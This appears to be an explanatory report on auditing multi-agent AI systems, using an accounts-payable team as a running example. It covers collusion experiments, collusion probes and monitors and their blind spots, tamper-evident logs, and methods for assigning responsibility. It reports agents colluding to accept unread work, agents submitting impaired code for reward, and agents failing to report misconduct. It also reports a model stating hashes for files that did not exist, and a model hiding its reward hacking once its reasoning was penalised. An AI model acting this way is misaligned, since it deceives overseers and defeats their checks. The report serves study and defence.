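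While the points continued, replacing one agent did not help for long. In 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model, the pair resumed accepting unread work within five rounds. An audit message that named the violation and deducted points cut the behaviour from 83% of rounds to 19% for GPT-6 Luna, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still did so in 82% of rounds and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 86%. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour, as did letting the agents send complete logs. With complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

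An accounts-payable team could easily end up in the same position. The policy might require the reviewer to read the whole delivery record even though the software cuts off long ones, and the company might count every late payment as the reviewer's mistake. An auditor should check whether the agents could have followed a rule before asking who broke it.

Training can also help. Luo and colleagues rewarded agents for accepting work only when the log had arrived, and the share of rounds in which both accepted unread work fell from 65% to 1%. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted unread work in only 8.5% of its verdicts. These results come from one game with one rule, and a program could check whether the log had arrived. A company would find it harder to train agents this way on rules that require judgement.

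### How Colosseum measures collusion

To say how much damage a group of agents has done, an auditor needs to know how well the team would have done without collusion. The most developed way of measuring this is an audit framework by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*. It has four steps:

1. The researchers give the agents a shared task, such as dividing up software tickets or scheduling hospital patients. They can calculate the team's score for any combination of choices, so they know the best possible outcome.
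2. The agents discuss the task on a public channel and then choose. This is the control run.
3. The researchers repeat the task from the same starting point, but give two randomly chosen agents a private channel. The instructions do not mention or hint at collusion.
4. They compare the choices and the messages in the two runs.

The loss is

Δ = F(best) − F(observed)

where F is the team's score. Honest agents may also fall short of the best outcome, so in practice the control run can serve as the benchmark.

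Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, must each claim one batch of invoices, and a batch claimed by two agents is worth nothing. There are two easy batches, two medium and two hard. An easy batch is worth 12 points and a medium one 6, whoever takes it. A hard batch is worth 8 points if A or B takes it but only 2 if C or D does. The team's highest possible total is 40 points, when A and B take the hard batches and C and D take the easy ones.

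In the control run, A and C take the easy batches, B takes a hard one and D takes a medium one. The agents make one small mistake and score 38. With a private channel, A and B agree to take both easy batches and tell the others that the medium ones are gone. C and D then take the hard batches, and the team scores 12 + 12 + 2 + 2 = 28, which is 12 below the best outcome and 10 below the control run.

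A loss of 10 could also come from poor planning, so Nakamura and colleagues calculate which agents bore it. An agent's regret is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. A and B have no regret. C and D could each have scored 6 instead of 2, so each has a regret of 4. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the coalition, which here is 4 − 0 = 4. It was zero in the control run.

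A language model reads the messages in the channels and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Three people rated 36 of the same transcripts, and the model's ratings agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person's did.

### Colluding on paper

Nakamura and colleagues ran this test on 19 models. With a private channel and ordinary instructions, the pair's advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so they found no reliable effect on what agents did. The advantage rose in 11 of the models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect.

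The experiment did find an effect on what the agents wrote. The average rating of their messages rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), a small change on a five-point scale where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. A second channel also gives agents more room to talk, and the experiment cannot fully separate that from the effect of privacy.

When the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the message rating rose by at least one point in 15. Even then, some agents planned in their messages to collude but did not follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Colluding agents running on Kimi-K2 gained no significant advantage even when they chose first, and they did not take better options that were open to them.

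A pair sometimes also gains at the others' expense without writing anything that the judge finds suspicious. Across the 19 models, a larger rise in the message rating did not go with a larger rise in the pair's advantage, so an auditor needs both messages and actions. An auditor who read only the messages might accuse two agents that talked about favouring each other but then paid every invoice correctly. Payments alone are not enough to tell a conspiracy from a misunderstanding.

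One result suggests that uninstructed collusion can affect actions too. When the researchers reran GPT-4.1 mini on 50 starting points instead of 10, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because it had shown a large rise in the main test, and they rightly call the finding exploratory.

In the hospital task, coalitions told to collude achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that distributes scarce supplies. The payer and the approver are the nearest equivalents in the accounts-payable team, so an auditor with limited time should read their messages first. Nakamura and colleagues significantly reduced collusion with two countermeasures: auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records.

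A real accounts department has no known best score, but an auditor can create one by planting test invoices. If 50 of 500 test invoices are false, the best outcome is to pay 450 and reject 50. The auditor can run the batch with and without private messages between the matcher and the reviewer, then compare the results.

### How well do detectors work?

Reading every message between agents would take too long, so researchers have built automatic detectors. Some analyze the messages, while others, called probes, are small classifiers that analyze a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. Published probes have separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

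*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) identifies three problems with earlier tests of collusion probes. In the paper's own test, committees of three to eight agents debated for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and one that hidden colluders wanted.

Earlier evaluations had often scored the discussion after the vote, when a rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option identifies successful collusion almost perfectly. Before the vote, the rule detects nothing. In real work, honest agents also approve things. When Mohsin and Rahman repeated the test with code reviews in which honest agents approved some of the changes, the same rule caught only 15% of collusion attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent cases (the false-positive rate).

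The earlier tests also compared agents told to collude with agents that were not, so a detector could succeed by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. Their reconstruction of one published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. An auditor who relied on it would often accuse agents that had refused to collude. The detector could still help reveal that somebody had slipped a malicious instruction into an invoice.

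Comparing probes with monitors that read the public discussion also makes the probes look better than they are, because the discussion often contains no evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The best monitor that Mohsin and Rahman could build using the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

They then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to go along, so the probe had to learn to detect that decision. The best version caught 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 10 of the accounts-payable team's 10,000 monthly payments involved collusion, and the probe worked equally well on payments, it would flag four or five of them along with about 100 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. The false-positive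 rate may also change with the work. A different probe from the same study, set to a 1% false-positive rate on one task, wrongly flagged 2.5% or 4% of innocent cases on another. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model does not have.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes a related probe for predicting when an agent under pressure from a colleague is about to reveal a secret. The probe caught 82% of these moments, compared with 26% for an untrained monitor with a similar rate of false alarms. But a simple word-counting classifier trained on the same examples did nearly as well, and the probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed.

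Reading messages works better when agents don't try to hide. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to recorded episodes of the game that Luo and colleagues used, where nobody had told the agents to collude. The probe did no better than chance, but a word-counting classifier did well because the agents had openly discussed breaking the rule. By contrast, *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors missed most successful contacts between hidden partners in its hardest condition.

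### Do agents report one another?

Tips from colleagues expose many human frauds, so an auditor would like to know whether agents report one another too. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, the scripted agent confessed to cheating in the team's chat, and about 30% of the other agents mentioned the confession in their final reports. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of cases, while the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. The confession also made this an easy test of whether agents report cheating.

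An agent that refuses to take part in misconduct may still not report it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, rewarding all of them for the group's result. They tested successive versions of the model in three scenarios, with 30 runs per version. The agents almost never did anything harmful themselves. They refused to join a cyberattack, take control from a human committee or sign a doctored safety report.

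How often they reported to people varied much more between versions. In the cyberattack scenario, an agent alerted the human evaluation team in 77% of runs with the earliest version tested and in none with the last, though in most runs at least one agent still considered raising the alarm in its reasoning. When the agents could have seized control from the committee, they reported to an inspector in every run with the earliest version, but in at most 7% of runs with any later version. Reports of the doctored document fell from 68% to about 37% and then partly recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the group, though they did not test this explanation. If it held generally, it would be a serious concern for auditors, because companies have good commercial reasons to train agents on team results.

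Questioning agents directly may work better than waiting for them to report one another. When an auditor questioned the agents in Cahyono's experiment, none covered for its partner. An outside auditor could, with little effort, question each agent separately and compare the answers with the bank's records.

### Should an auditor rely on such reports?

The best argument for relying on agents' reports is that a colleague sees messages and half-finished work that an outsider may never receive. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving some agents the job of reporting misconduct, with a bounty when an overseer confirms it. It argues that even unreliable reports would deter collusion by raising the perceived risk. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme that also hides the reporter's identity and rewards colluders only if they report the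 plan before anyone carries it out. The case for deterrence is weaker, since two of Cahyono's three models barely changed their behaviour when an audit message penalised them.

Agents that run on the same model may also all fail to report a problem. If five agents run on a model that rarely reports, adding a sixth copy will not help much, for the same reason that adding reviewers on the same model does not. So an auditor cannot treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing happened.

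The other danger is false accusations, because ordinary teamwork can resemble collusion. The detector that flagged agents that refused also flagged 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly in private. Agents can also misjudge one another, as when Anthropic's three program-rewriting agents mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction. A mistaken report could hold up a legitimate payment, and a dishonest agent might accuse the reviewer that was about to expose it.

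Bounties can make this worse. Suppose an agent earns b points for a report that proves true and loses c points for one that proves false. If it cares only about points, it should report whenever its confidence q satisfies

q > c / (b + c)

If false reports carry no penalty, even the slightest suspicion is worth reporting. If the penalty for a false report equals the reward for a correct one, the agent should report when it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should report only when it is more than 90% sure. A higher penalty prevents false accusations but also suppresses true reports. Malenfant's experiments suggest that some models would follow this arithmetic closely and others would not.

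An auditor can measure how often agents fail to report misconduct, and how often they report permitted behavior, by adding scripted colleagues to a test run. One admits to approving invoices without opening them. Another does something unusual but permitted, such as paying a supplier early because the finance director has agreed to a discount. The share of agents that report the first colleague shows how far the auditor can rely on them to report misconduct, and the share that report the second is their false-positive rate. The test should use the company's real reporting channel, because a report that only reaches the orchestrator does not help an outsider. Even if the agents do well on this test, the auditor should treat each report as a lead and confirm it with the bank or the supplier.

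### How far do these experiments predict real conduct?

Experiments that tell agents to collude show what they can do, but not how often they would do it at work. Incentives can have a similar effect to instructions. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, six of seven models submitted impaired code in 35% to 76% of attempts when the simulation rewarded them for getting it past review, while GPT-5 largely refused. *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) found that agents in competitive games took up secret tools for colluding even though the instructions described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. However, the agents in those games were supposed to win, whereas an agent that matches invoices has no rival to beat.

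Other features of the experiments could make their results too reassuring. Colosseum's tasks end after a single decision, so they leave out habits that build up in memory. In the game that Luo and colleagues used, collusion never appeared in the first round, but about 94% of pairs across ten untrained models eventually colluded, so a one-round test would have missed it. Collusion has also happened outside experiments designed to produce it, most notably in 2026, when about 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat a test.

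The percentages from these studies are therefore a poor guide to any particular team. The conditions that produced collusion are more useful because an auditor can look for them. The clearest warning sign is a target that agents can meet only by breaking a rule, especially if they also keep long memories of working together. If the accounts-payable team has such a target, the auditor should test the team on a simulated month of invoices, with its usual memory and incentives, instead of on a single batch.

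## What must be recorded, and can the record be believed?

To find out what the team did in March, an auditor needs records detailed enough to reconstruct each payment, because a simulated month of invoices cannot show what actually happened. The auditor also has to know who could have altered the records and what they leave out.

### What the record of one payment should contain

To reconstruct the $8,400 carton payment, an outsider would need at least these six things:

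| Item | In the carton payment | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | The particular copy that reviewed the match, not just the name of its model | Whether different agents reviewed and approved |
| Model version and instructions | The exact version, settings and prompt in use that day | Whether somebody had changed the agent's instructions |
| Parent assignment | The orchestrator's message opening the case | Who asked for the work |
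| Authority relied on | The finance director's standing instruction and the payer's permission, with any expiry date | Whether the permission was still valid |
| Tool calls and results | The query for the purchase order and the order that came back | What the matcher compared |
| Grounds for approval | The order, delivery record and budget line behind the decision | Whether the approval fits this payment |

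Each entry also needs a time, so that the auditor can tell whether the approval came before the payment.

A log entry can be of little use if it leaves out necessary details. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the answer. They therefore measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each action. If the carton payment took eight actions and the log lists all eight but keeps only half of the necessary fields for each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 50%.

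*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a compact receipt for every tool call, containing an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and result, the time and a digital signature. Software between the agent and the tool writes the receipt, so the auditor does not depend on the agent's account. But a hash can only confirm a document that the auditor already has. A deleted purchase order cannot be recovered from the receipt, so the company must keep the documents as well.

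The grounds for approval are the hardest to record. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which every message must cite the earlier messages it acts on and state its intended effect. The approver's message would cite the reviewer's report and commit to paying $8,400 to a particular account. *Audita* treats a citation as an admission that the agent acted because of the cited message. However, an agent could cite a delivery record it never opened, so an auditor should also look for the tool call that fetched the record.

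### The requirements in "Auditable Agents"

In *Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, Nian and colleagues turn the auditor's questions into five requirements for a system. They also propose an Auditability Card, on which a developer or company answers one question about each requirement and a sixth about missing logs. The table includes their sample answers for Aegis, the same group's program, which inspects each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

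| Requirement | Question on the card | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision |
| Lifecycle coverage | Which stages does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not delegation |
| Policy checkability | Which rules can software check from the record? | Configurable rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
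| Responsibility attribution | How much of the chain of responsibility is available? | The agent that acted and its session, but only part of the chain above it |
| Evidence integrity | What protects the record from alteration? | Signatures and linked hashes |
| None (a stress test) | What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery |

A system counts as auditable only if it reaches a minimum score on all five requirements, so even an extremely detailed log fails if anyone can rewrite it. Nian and colleagues do not suggest what those minimums should be. In their survey of existing work, lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected requirements.

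Delay is a poor reason not to record everything, though it is a common objection. In Nian and colleagues' tests, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, including the check and the signed record, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Blocking is a bigger problem, because Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If each invoice needs ten tool calls, the accounts-payable team makes 100,000 calls a month, and the same error rate would flag 1,200 legitimate ones.

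The card would help an auditor plan the work, but the company fills it in. The auditor can test the company's answers by submitting an invoice that the policy should block, then checking whether the blocked attempt appears in the log. The gap in Aegis's coverage of delegation would be serious for the accounts-payable team, because the log could show that the payer sent the money but not who asked it to.

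### How a hash chain exposes a change

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log file can change an entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect such a change, though it does not prevent one. It relies on hashes, which are short values that software computes from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

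Suppose the reviewer objected to the carton payment because only 600 cartons had arrived, but the payer sent the money anyway. Later, somebody at the company replaces the objection with an approval. In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, whereas real ones often have 64.

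| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matcher reports a match for 1,200 cartons | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Reviewer objects: 600 cartons delivered | 40ab | 9b52 |
| 3 | Payer sends $8,400 | d93f | 1e07 |

The change to entry 2 alters its hash and therefore the hash of entry 3. If someone edits only the text, the stored hashes no longer match the recomputed ones, and the auditor can see that the mismatch starts at entry 2. But someone who controls the whole log can replace both hashes and produce a consistent chain. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a consistent chain. To detect either kind of tampering, the auditor needs a copy of the final hash, d93f, saved beforehand.

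Digital signatures make entries harder to rewrite. Software signs an entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If the reviewer's software signed entry 2, the culprit needs the reviewer's key to sign the false version. Signatures offer little protection if the company stores all the keys.

### Tree-structured logs and outside witnesses

With a single chain, an auditor who wants to verify one payment may have to recompute the hashes of thousands of others. A tree-structured log, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. For the same three entries, software first computes a separate hash for each, called a, b and c. It then combines them in pairs:

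d = H(a, b)

root = H(d, c)

The root summarises the whole log. The company sends it to a witness outside its control, such as the auditor or an insurer. To prove later that entry 2 belongs to the log, the company supplies the entry with a and c. The auditor computes b from the entry, d from a and b, and the root from d and c, then compares this root with the witness's copy. If somebody has replaced the reviewer's objection, the roots will differ.

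The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. In a log of 10,000 payments with one entry each, the auditor can check any one payment without seeing the others, using at most 14 supporting hashes, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

The witness should also check that each new root extends the previous one. Otherwise, the company could drop old entries or show different versions of the log to different people. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that certificate transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, already works this way. In Du and Chen's design, the machine vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root.

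An entry is protected only once the witness receives the root that covers it. If the company sends the root at midnight, someone could rewrite the reviewer's objection at six in the evening without leaving a trace. Sending a root every few minutes would shorten this window. A root cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

### Records produced inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, or enclave, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor then signs a report containing a hash of the program and its configuration.

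For entry 3, the auditor would follow Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure in four steps:

1. Verify the hardware's signature on the report, and compare its hash with the published hash of the approved payment software.
2. Confirm that the report ties the key that signed entry 3 to that software, so that no other program could have signed it.
3. Check that entry 3 belongs to the log whose root the witness holds.
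4. Repeat the check of the payment itself with a different model or a fixed program, and treat any disagreement as a finding.

If all of these succeed, the company cannot have typed in entry 3 by hand. But Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that attestation proves which code ran, not that it behaved correctly. If a matcher inside an enclave misreads a delivery record, the resulting record is authentic but wrong. They also say that methods for proving the outputs of the largest models are not ready for production.

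### Which alterations does each grade of evidence expose?

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified it without detection.

| Grade | Evidence | Agent alters its record | Operator, host or provider rewrites the log after sealing | Provider invents a record before sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 1 | Ordinary logs controlled by the provider | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden |
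| 2 | Signed entries in a log with an outside witness | Exposed | Exposed | Hidden |
| 3 | The same, produced inside attested hardware | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

A compromise of the attested hardware can go undetected at any grade. An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on, so an audit that relies on nine attested records and one ordinary log gets a grade of 1.

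OpenAI's o3 reported hashes for files that did not exist. Those hashes would get a grade of 0 because the agent itself supplied them, and a number adds no credibility unless software outside the agent's control computed it.

Nian and colleagues use a different scale, which runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained records to signed records. The two scales can disagree considerably. Aegis reaches the top of Nian and colleagues' scale, but it would get only a 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's unless an outside witness held the roots. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale is more useful to an outside auditor, who has to consider that the company may have rewritten its own log.

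Du and Chen compared signed and unsigned logs in a simulation of robots working together. They added forged messages to a signed log and to an unsigned copy, then used their software to determine who was responsible for an accident. The forgeries made an innocent participant look responsible in all 450 tests of the unsigned copy, but did not change the result for the signed log. The system could not prevent deletions, but it flagged them and reported a range of possible responsibility, which always included the true value.

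For the accounts-payable team, grade 2 seems a sensible minimum. It shows when an objection has been rewritten, and the bank's statement should reveal an invented payment. The statement would not reveal an invented review, so a company that wants outsiders to rely on its reviewer agent has the best reason to pay for grade 3.

### Why an unaltered record may still be incomplete

All these techniques protect what is in the log, but they can't show that the log covers everything that happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm that records hashes of public web addresses. When the firm examined its collection of 3,413, it had to exclude 82 because it might not have read them fully. For 74 of those, the file stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the firm's software. A hash of such a file is correct, and the firm could sign it and have a witness hold it, but the hash covers only part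 of the page.

Likewise, if the software cuts off a long delivery record, the log will contain a faithful copy of only the part the matcher received. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what the system left out and why. For example, a March log might be labelled as covering all supplier payments from the main bank account but not refunds, which another team handles. If a record lacks this information, the auditor should draw no conclusions beyond what the record contains.

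A company can make such a statement falsely or by mistake, so the auditor still has to compare the log with records the team does not control. The auditor should get these records directly from the bank or supplier, not through the agents' tools.

**Bank records.** Suppose the bank lists 10,003 transfers in March and the team's log lists 10,000 payments. The auditor compares the amount, date and account of each item and finds that only 9,996 match. Seven transfers therefore have no entry in the log, and four entries have no transfer at the bank. The totals differ by only three because these discrepancies partly cancel, so the auditor should trace each of the eleven unmatched items. Some may have innocent explanations, such as a payment that the bank processed on April 1 or a transfer that the treasurer made by hand.

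Matching the amounts and the number of items is not enough, because a fraudster can change the account and leave both the same. Similarly, in the web-address firm's case, 294 of the 298 pages that changed between visits kept the same length, so a check of length alone would have missed nearly every change.

**Supplier records.** A supplier's statement lists the invoices it sent, the payments it received and any credit for returned goods. The auditor can use it to find an invoice that the team never opened, which bank records would not show because it was never paid. The auditor should pick some of the suppliers to check from purchasing or warehouse records, because the team's own log may not list every supplier.

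The warehouse's server may show whether the reviewer looked at the delivery record, if it keeps a list of which account requested which file. Neither the bank nor the supplier has this information. If the log contains an approval at 2:05 but the server received no request from the reviewer that day, the reviewer probably did not consult the record itself, though it may have read a copy. The auditor can also compare the model vendor's usage records with the company's traces. If the vendor counted 52,000 calls and the traces contain 49,000, the auditor should ask about the other 3,000, some of which may belong to different teams.

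Server records may also reveal messages that agents exchanged outside the recorded channel, such as notes in a shared folder. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in a simulation out of the recorded channel, their software missed 15.7% of the responsibility it would otherwise have assigned, but it did not wrongly blame any agent as a result. An auditor whose log has this kind of gap can still report what the evidence shows, but should not declare the agents it doesn't implicate innocent.

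If there is no log, an auditor may still learn a little from the finished text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. After the researchers stripped all identifying information, it scored only 21% to 24%, which is not clearly better than guessing, although other methods scored 0% to 4%. The company has to install the method before the agents write anything, and the method can't show whether they followed a policy.

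### Is written reasoning evidence of motive?

A trace may include the reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted. An auditor can sometimes use this reasoning to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate violation. For example, Luo and colleagues' agents wrote notes in which they loosened the rule for themselves, and an auditor who found a similar note would know where to look next.

Agents do not always act on what they write, as the "collusion on paper" in Colosseum showed. A suspicious note is therefore a lead, and the auditor still has to check whether the agent acted on it.

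Innocent-looking reasoning is even weaker evidence, because training can teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

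During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the true number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

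In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. But this was one small run of one model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An auditor should ask the model's vendor whether training ever put pressure on the model's written reasoning, though the vendor may not know. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

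The safest finding about the carton payment would describe what the reviewer did, for example that it approved the match without requesting the delivery record. If the auditor needs to know why, rerunning the case with a different incentive provides better evidence than the reviewer's explanation. If the reviewer starts opening delivery records once late payments no longer count against it, the pressure to pay on time probably explains why it skipped the check.

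### How well can auditors trace a failure to an agent and a step?

Even a complete and authentic log may not show which agent went wrong. The usual starting point for measuring this problem is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and others published in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. According to Du and Chen, the best methods in the original study named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

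Du and Chen repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model. Depending on how they asked it to search the log, it found the right agent in 41% to 51% of cases and the right step in 26% to 34%. Current models may do better. But even a perfect score would give an auditor an incomplete account, because each label names only one agent at fault. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose job was to check or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label named a different agent.

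*Audita* allows several agents to share the responsibility, or none to have any. For a payment that went to an unregistered bank account, it would work as follows:

1. The auditor defines the harmful outcome.
2. The software collects every signed message that led to it, by following the citations backwards.
3. It drops messages whose intended effect never happened, such as a second payment instruction that the bank rejected as a duplicate.
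4. It reruns the case with some of the remaining actions changed, to see whether the harm still occurs.
5. It compares the conduct of each agent involved with the duties that the company had registered for it.

A required action that an agent never took also counts as a possible cause. The degree of responsibility for a set of actions is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of actions in the smallest set that would have averted the harm if changed, and |W| is the number of other events that the calculation must hold fixed. Each agent gets the highest score of any set that includes one of its actions.

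Suppose the matcher and the reviewer both failed to check the account, and either could have stopped the payment. Changing one action is enough, so each agent scores 1. The scores are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. Now suppose the software releases a payment when either of two approvers agrees, and both agreed. Changing one approval would not have stopped the payment, so X contains both and each approver scores ½.

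Du and Chen tested *Audita* on a team of agents that solved school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the answers and a verifier. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. The error was 0.589 when a language model read the log and named a culprit, and 0.159 with *Audita*. Another method, which averages each agent's contribution over different groupings of agents, had an error of 0.223 but did better than *Audita* on the smallest model. The comparison favours *Audita* somewhat, because Du and Chen defined the true degrees using the same theory of responsibility that *Audita* applies.

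In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, *Audita* named no culprit, while the language models named one in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An auditor who asks a model which agent caused a loss should therefore expect a name whether or not one is justified.

*Audita*'s advantage depends on rerunning the case. On the Who&When logs, which could not be rerun, a reduced version found the right agent in 40.8% of cases and the right step in 32.1%, about the same as the language models. An exact rerun requires fixed model versions and software that runs one case at a time. With a model on a vendor's servers, the auditor has to repeat the run many times and report a probability. An accounts-payable auditor would also need a copy of the system that can't send real money, and might be unable to rerun a case exactly after the vendor withdraws the model.

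The computation doubles with each additional possible cause. Du and Chen could handle about eight possible causes in one second, so at that rate 30 would take about seven weeks. All their evidence comes from simulations and test problems, not from a working business.

The result also depends on the duties the company registered. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. A company could therefore protect an agent, or itself, by writing weak duties. The auditor should compare the registered duties with the company's policy and publish the standard with the verdict.

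### Tracing unfinished work

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the work instead of the harm. Its system, iCORE, keeps one record of what the agents did and another of what work remains and who has it. Links between the two records show which evidence justifies each change. If the reviewer marks the carton match as checked, iCORE looks for the action and the document that support this.

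One of its measures is the share of the work with proper support:

soundness = Σ wᵢJᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the importance of task i, and Jᵢ is 1 if evidence supports every relevant claim about the task and 0 otherwise. If matching, reviewing, approving and paying count equally and only the review lacks evidence, soundness is 75%. A separate measure shows whether another available agent would have been clearly better suited to each task.

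In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the combined record was enough to reconstruct all the unsupported work and poor assignments. When the system also reported the defects to the agents and checked their repairs, average performance on the required tasks rose from 0.638 to 0.789 in controlled runs and from 0.356 to 0.667 with a real but very small language model (half a billion parameters).

These figures are not comparable with the Who&When results because they do not measure how often iCORE identifies the right culprit. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agents cooperate. A colluding reviewer might supply convincing but false evidence, and iCORE would catch it only if the rules for checking evidence were good enough. iCORE's main attraction for an auditor is that it can reveal a missing review even when the payment happened to be correct.

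### Harms that no single agent caused

In the earlier example of the changed account number on the carton invoice, every agent followed its instructions. A method that must name a culprit would probably name the payer. *Audita* could report that the payer contributed to the loss without breaching any duty. It can also include human supervisors, so it would attribute the fault to the finance director if the record assigns the director a duty to turn the policy into instructions.

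In 600 of Du and Chen's simulated incidents, a malicious participant with a valid key arranged events so that an innocent one became a genuine cause of the harm. The innocent participant's responsibility score rose to 1 every time, but the system never found it at fault, because it had done nothing its duties forbade. An auditor should therefore report who caused the harm separately from who breached a duty.

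Harm can also arise between organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, a supplier's agent might raise its price whenever orders increase, while the company's agent orders more whenever it expects a price rise. Each company's log would contain only reasonable decisions, so an auditor would need both logs to see that the agents were driving up prices and orders. Nian and colleagues list combining several parties' partial records into one verdict as an unsolved problem.

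Some harms have no decisive moment. The accounts-payable team might pay many small suppliers a few days late, with a defensible reason each time, until one of them runs out of money. *Audita* cannot handle such gradual harm because it needs an event to trace back from. The auditor would do better to compare payment dates over several months than to read individual traces.

### What do such records cost?

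Storing the agents' traces is probably the smallest cost, and reading them would cost far more. If each payment left a trace of 15,000 lines, about as long as those Cemri and colleagues read, 10,000 payments a month would produce about 12 gigabytes at 80 characters a line. Copies of invoices would add to this, but an ordinary company could still afford the storage.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with a permanent record. Traces may contain bank details, employees' names and private emails, and data-protection law may require the company to collect less of this data or delete it sooner. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but say they have not worked out which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

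One partial solution is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the personal data in a separate store, where the company can delete it. The software should add a secret random value to the data before hashing it, because otherwise someone could recover a bank account number by trying every possibility. Once the data is deleted, an auditor can still verify that the log is intact but can no longer read what the agent saw, so the company should keep the data at least until the audit is over.

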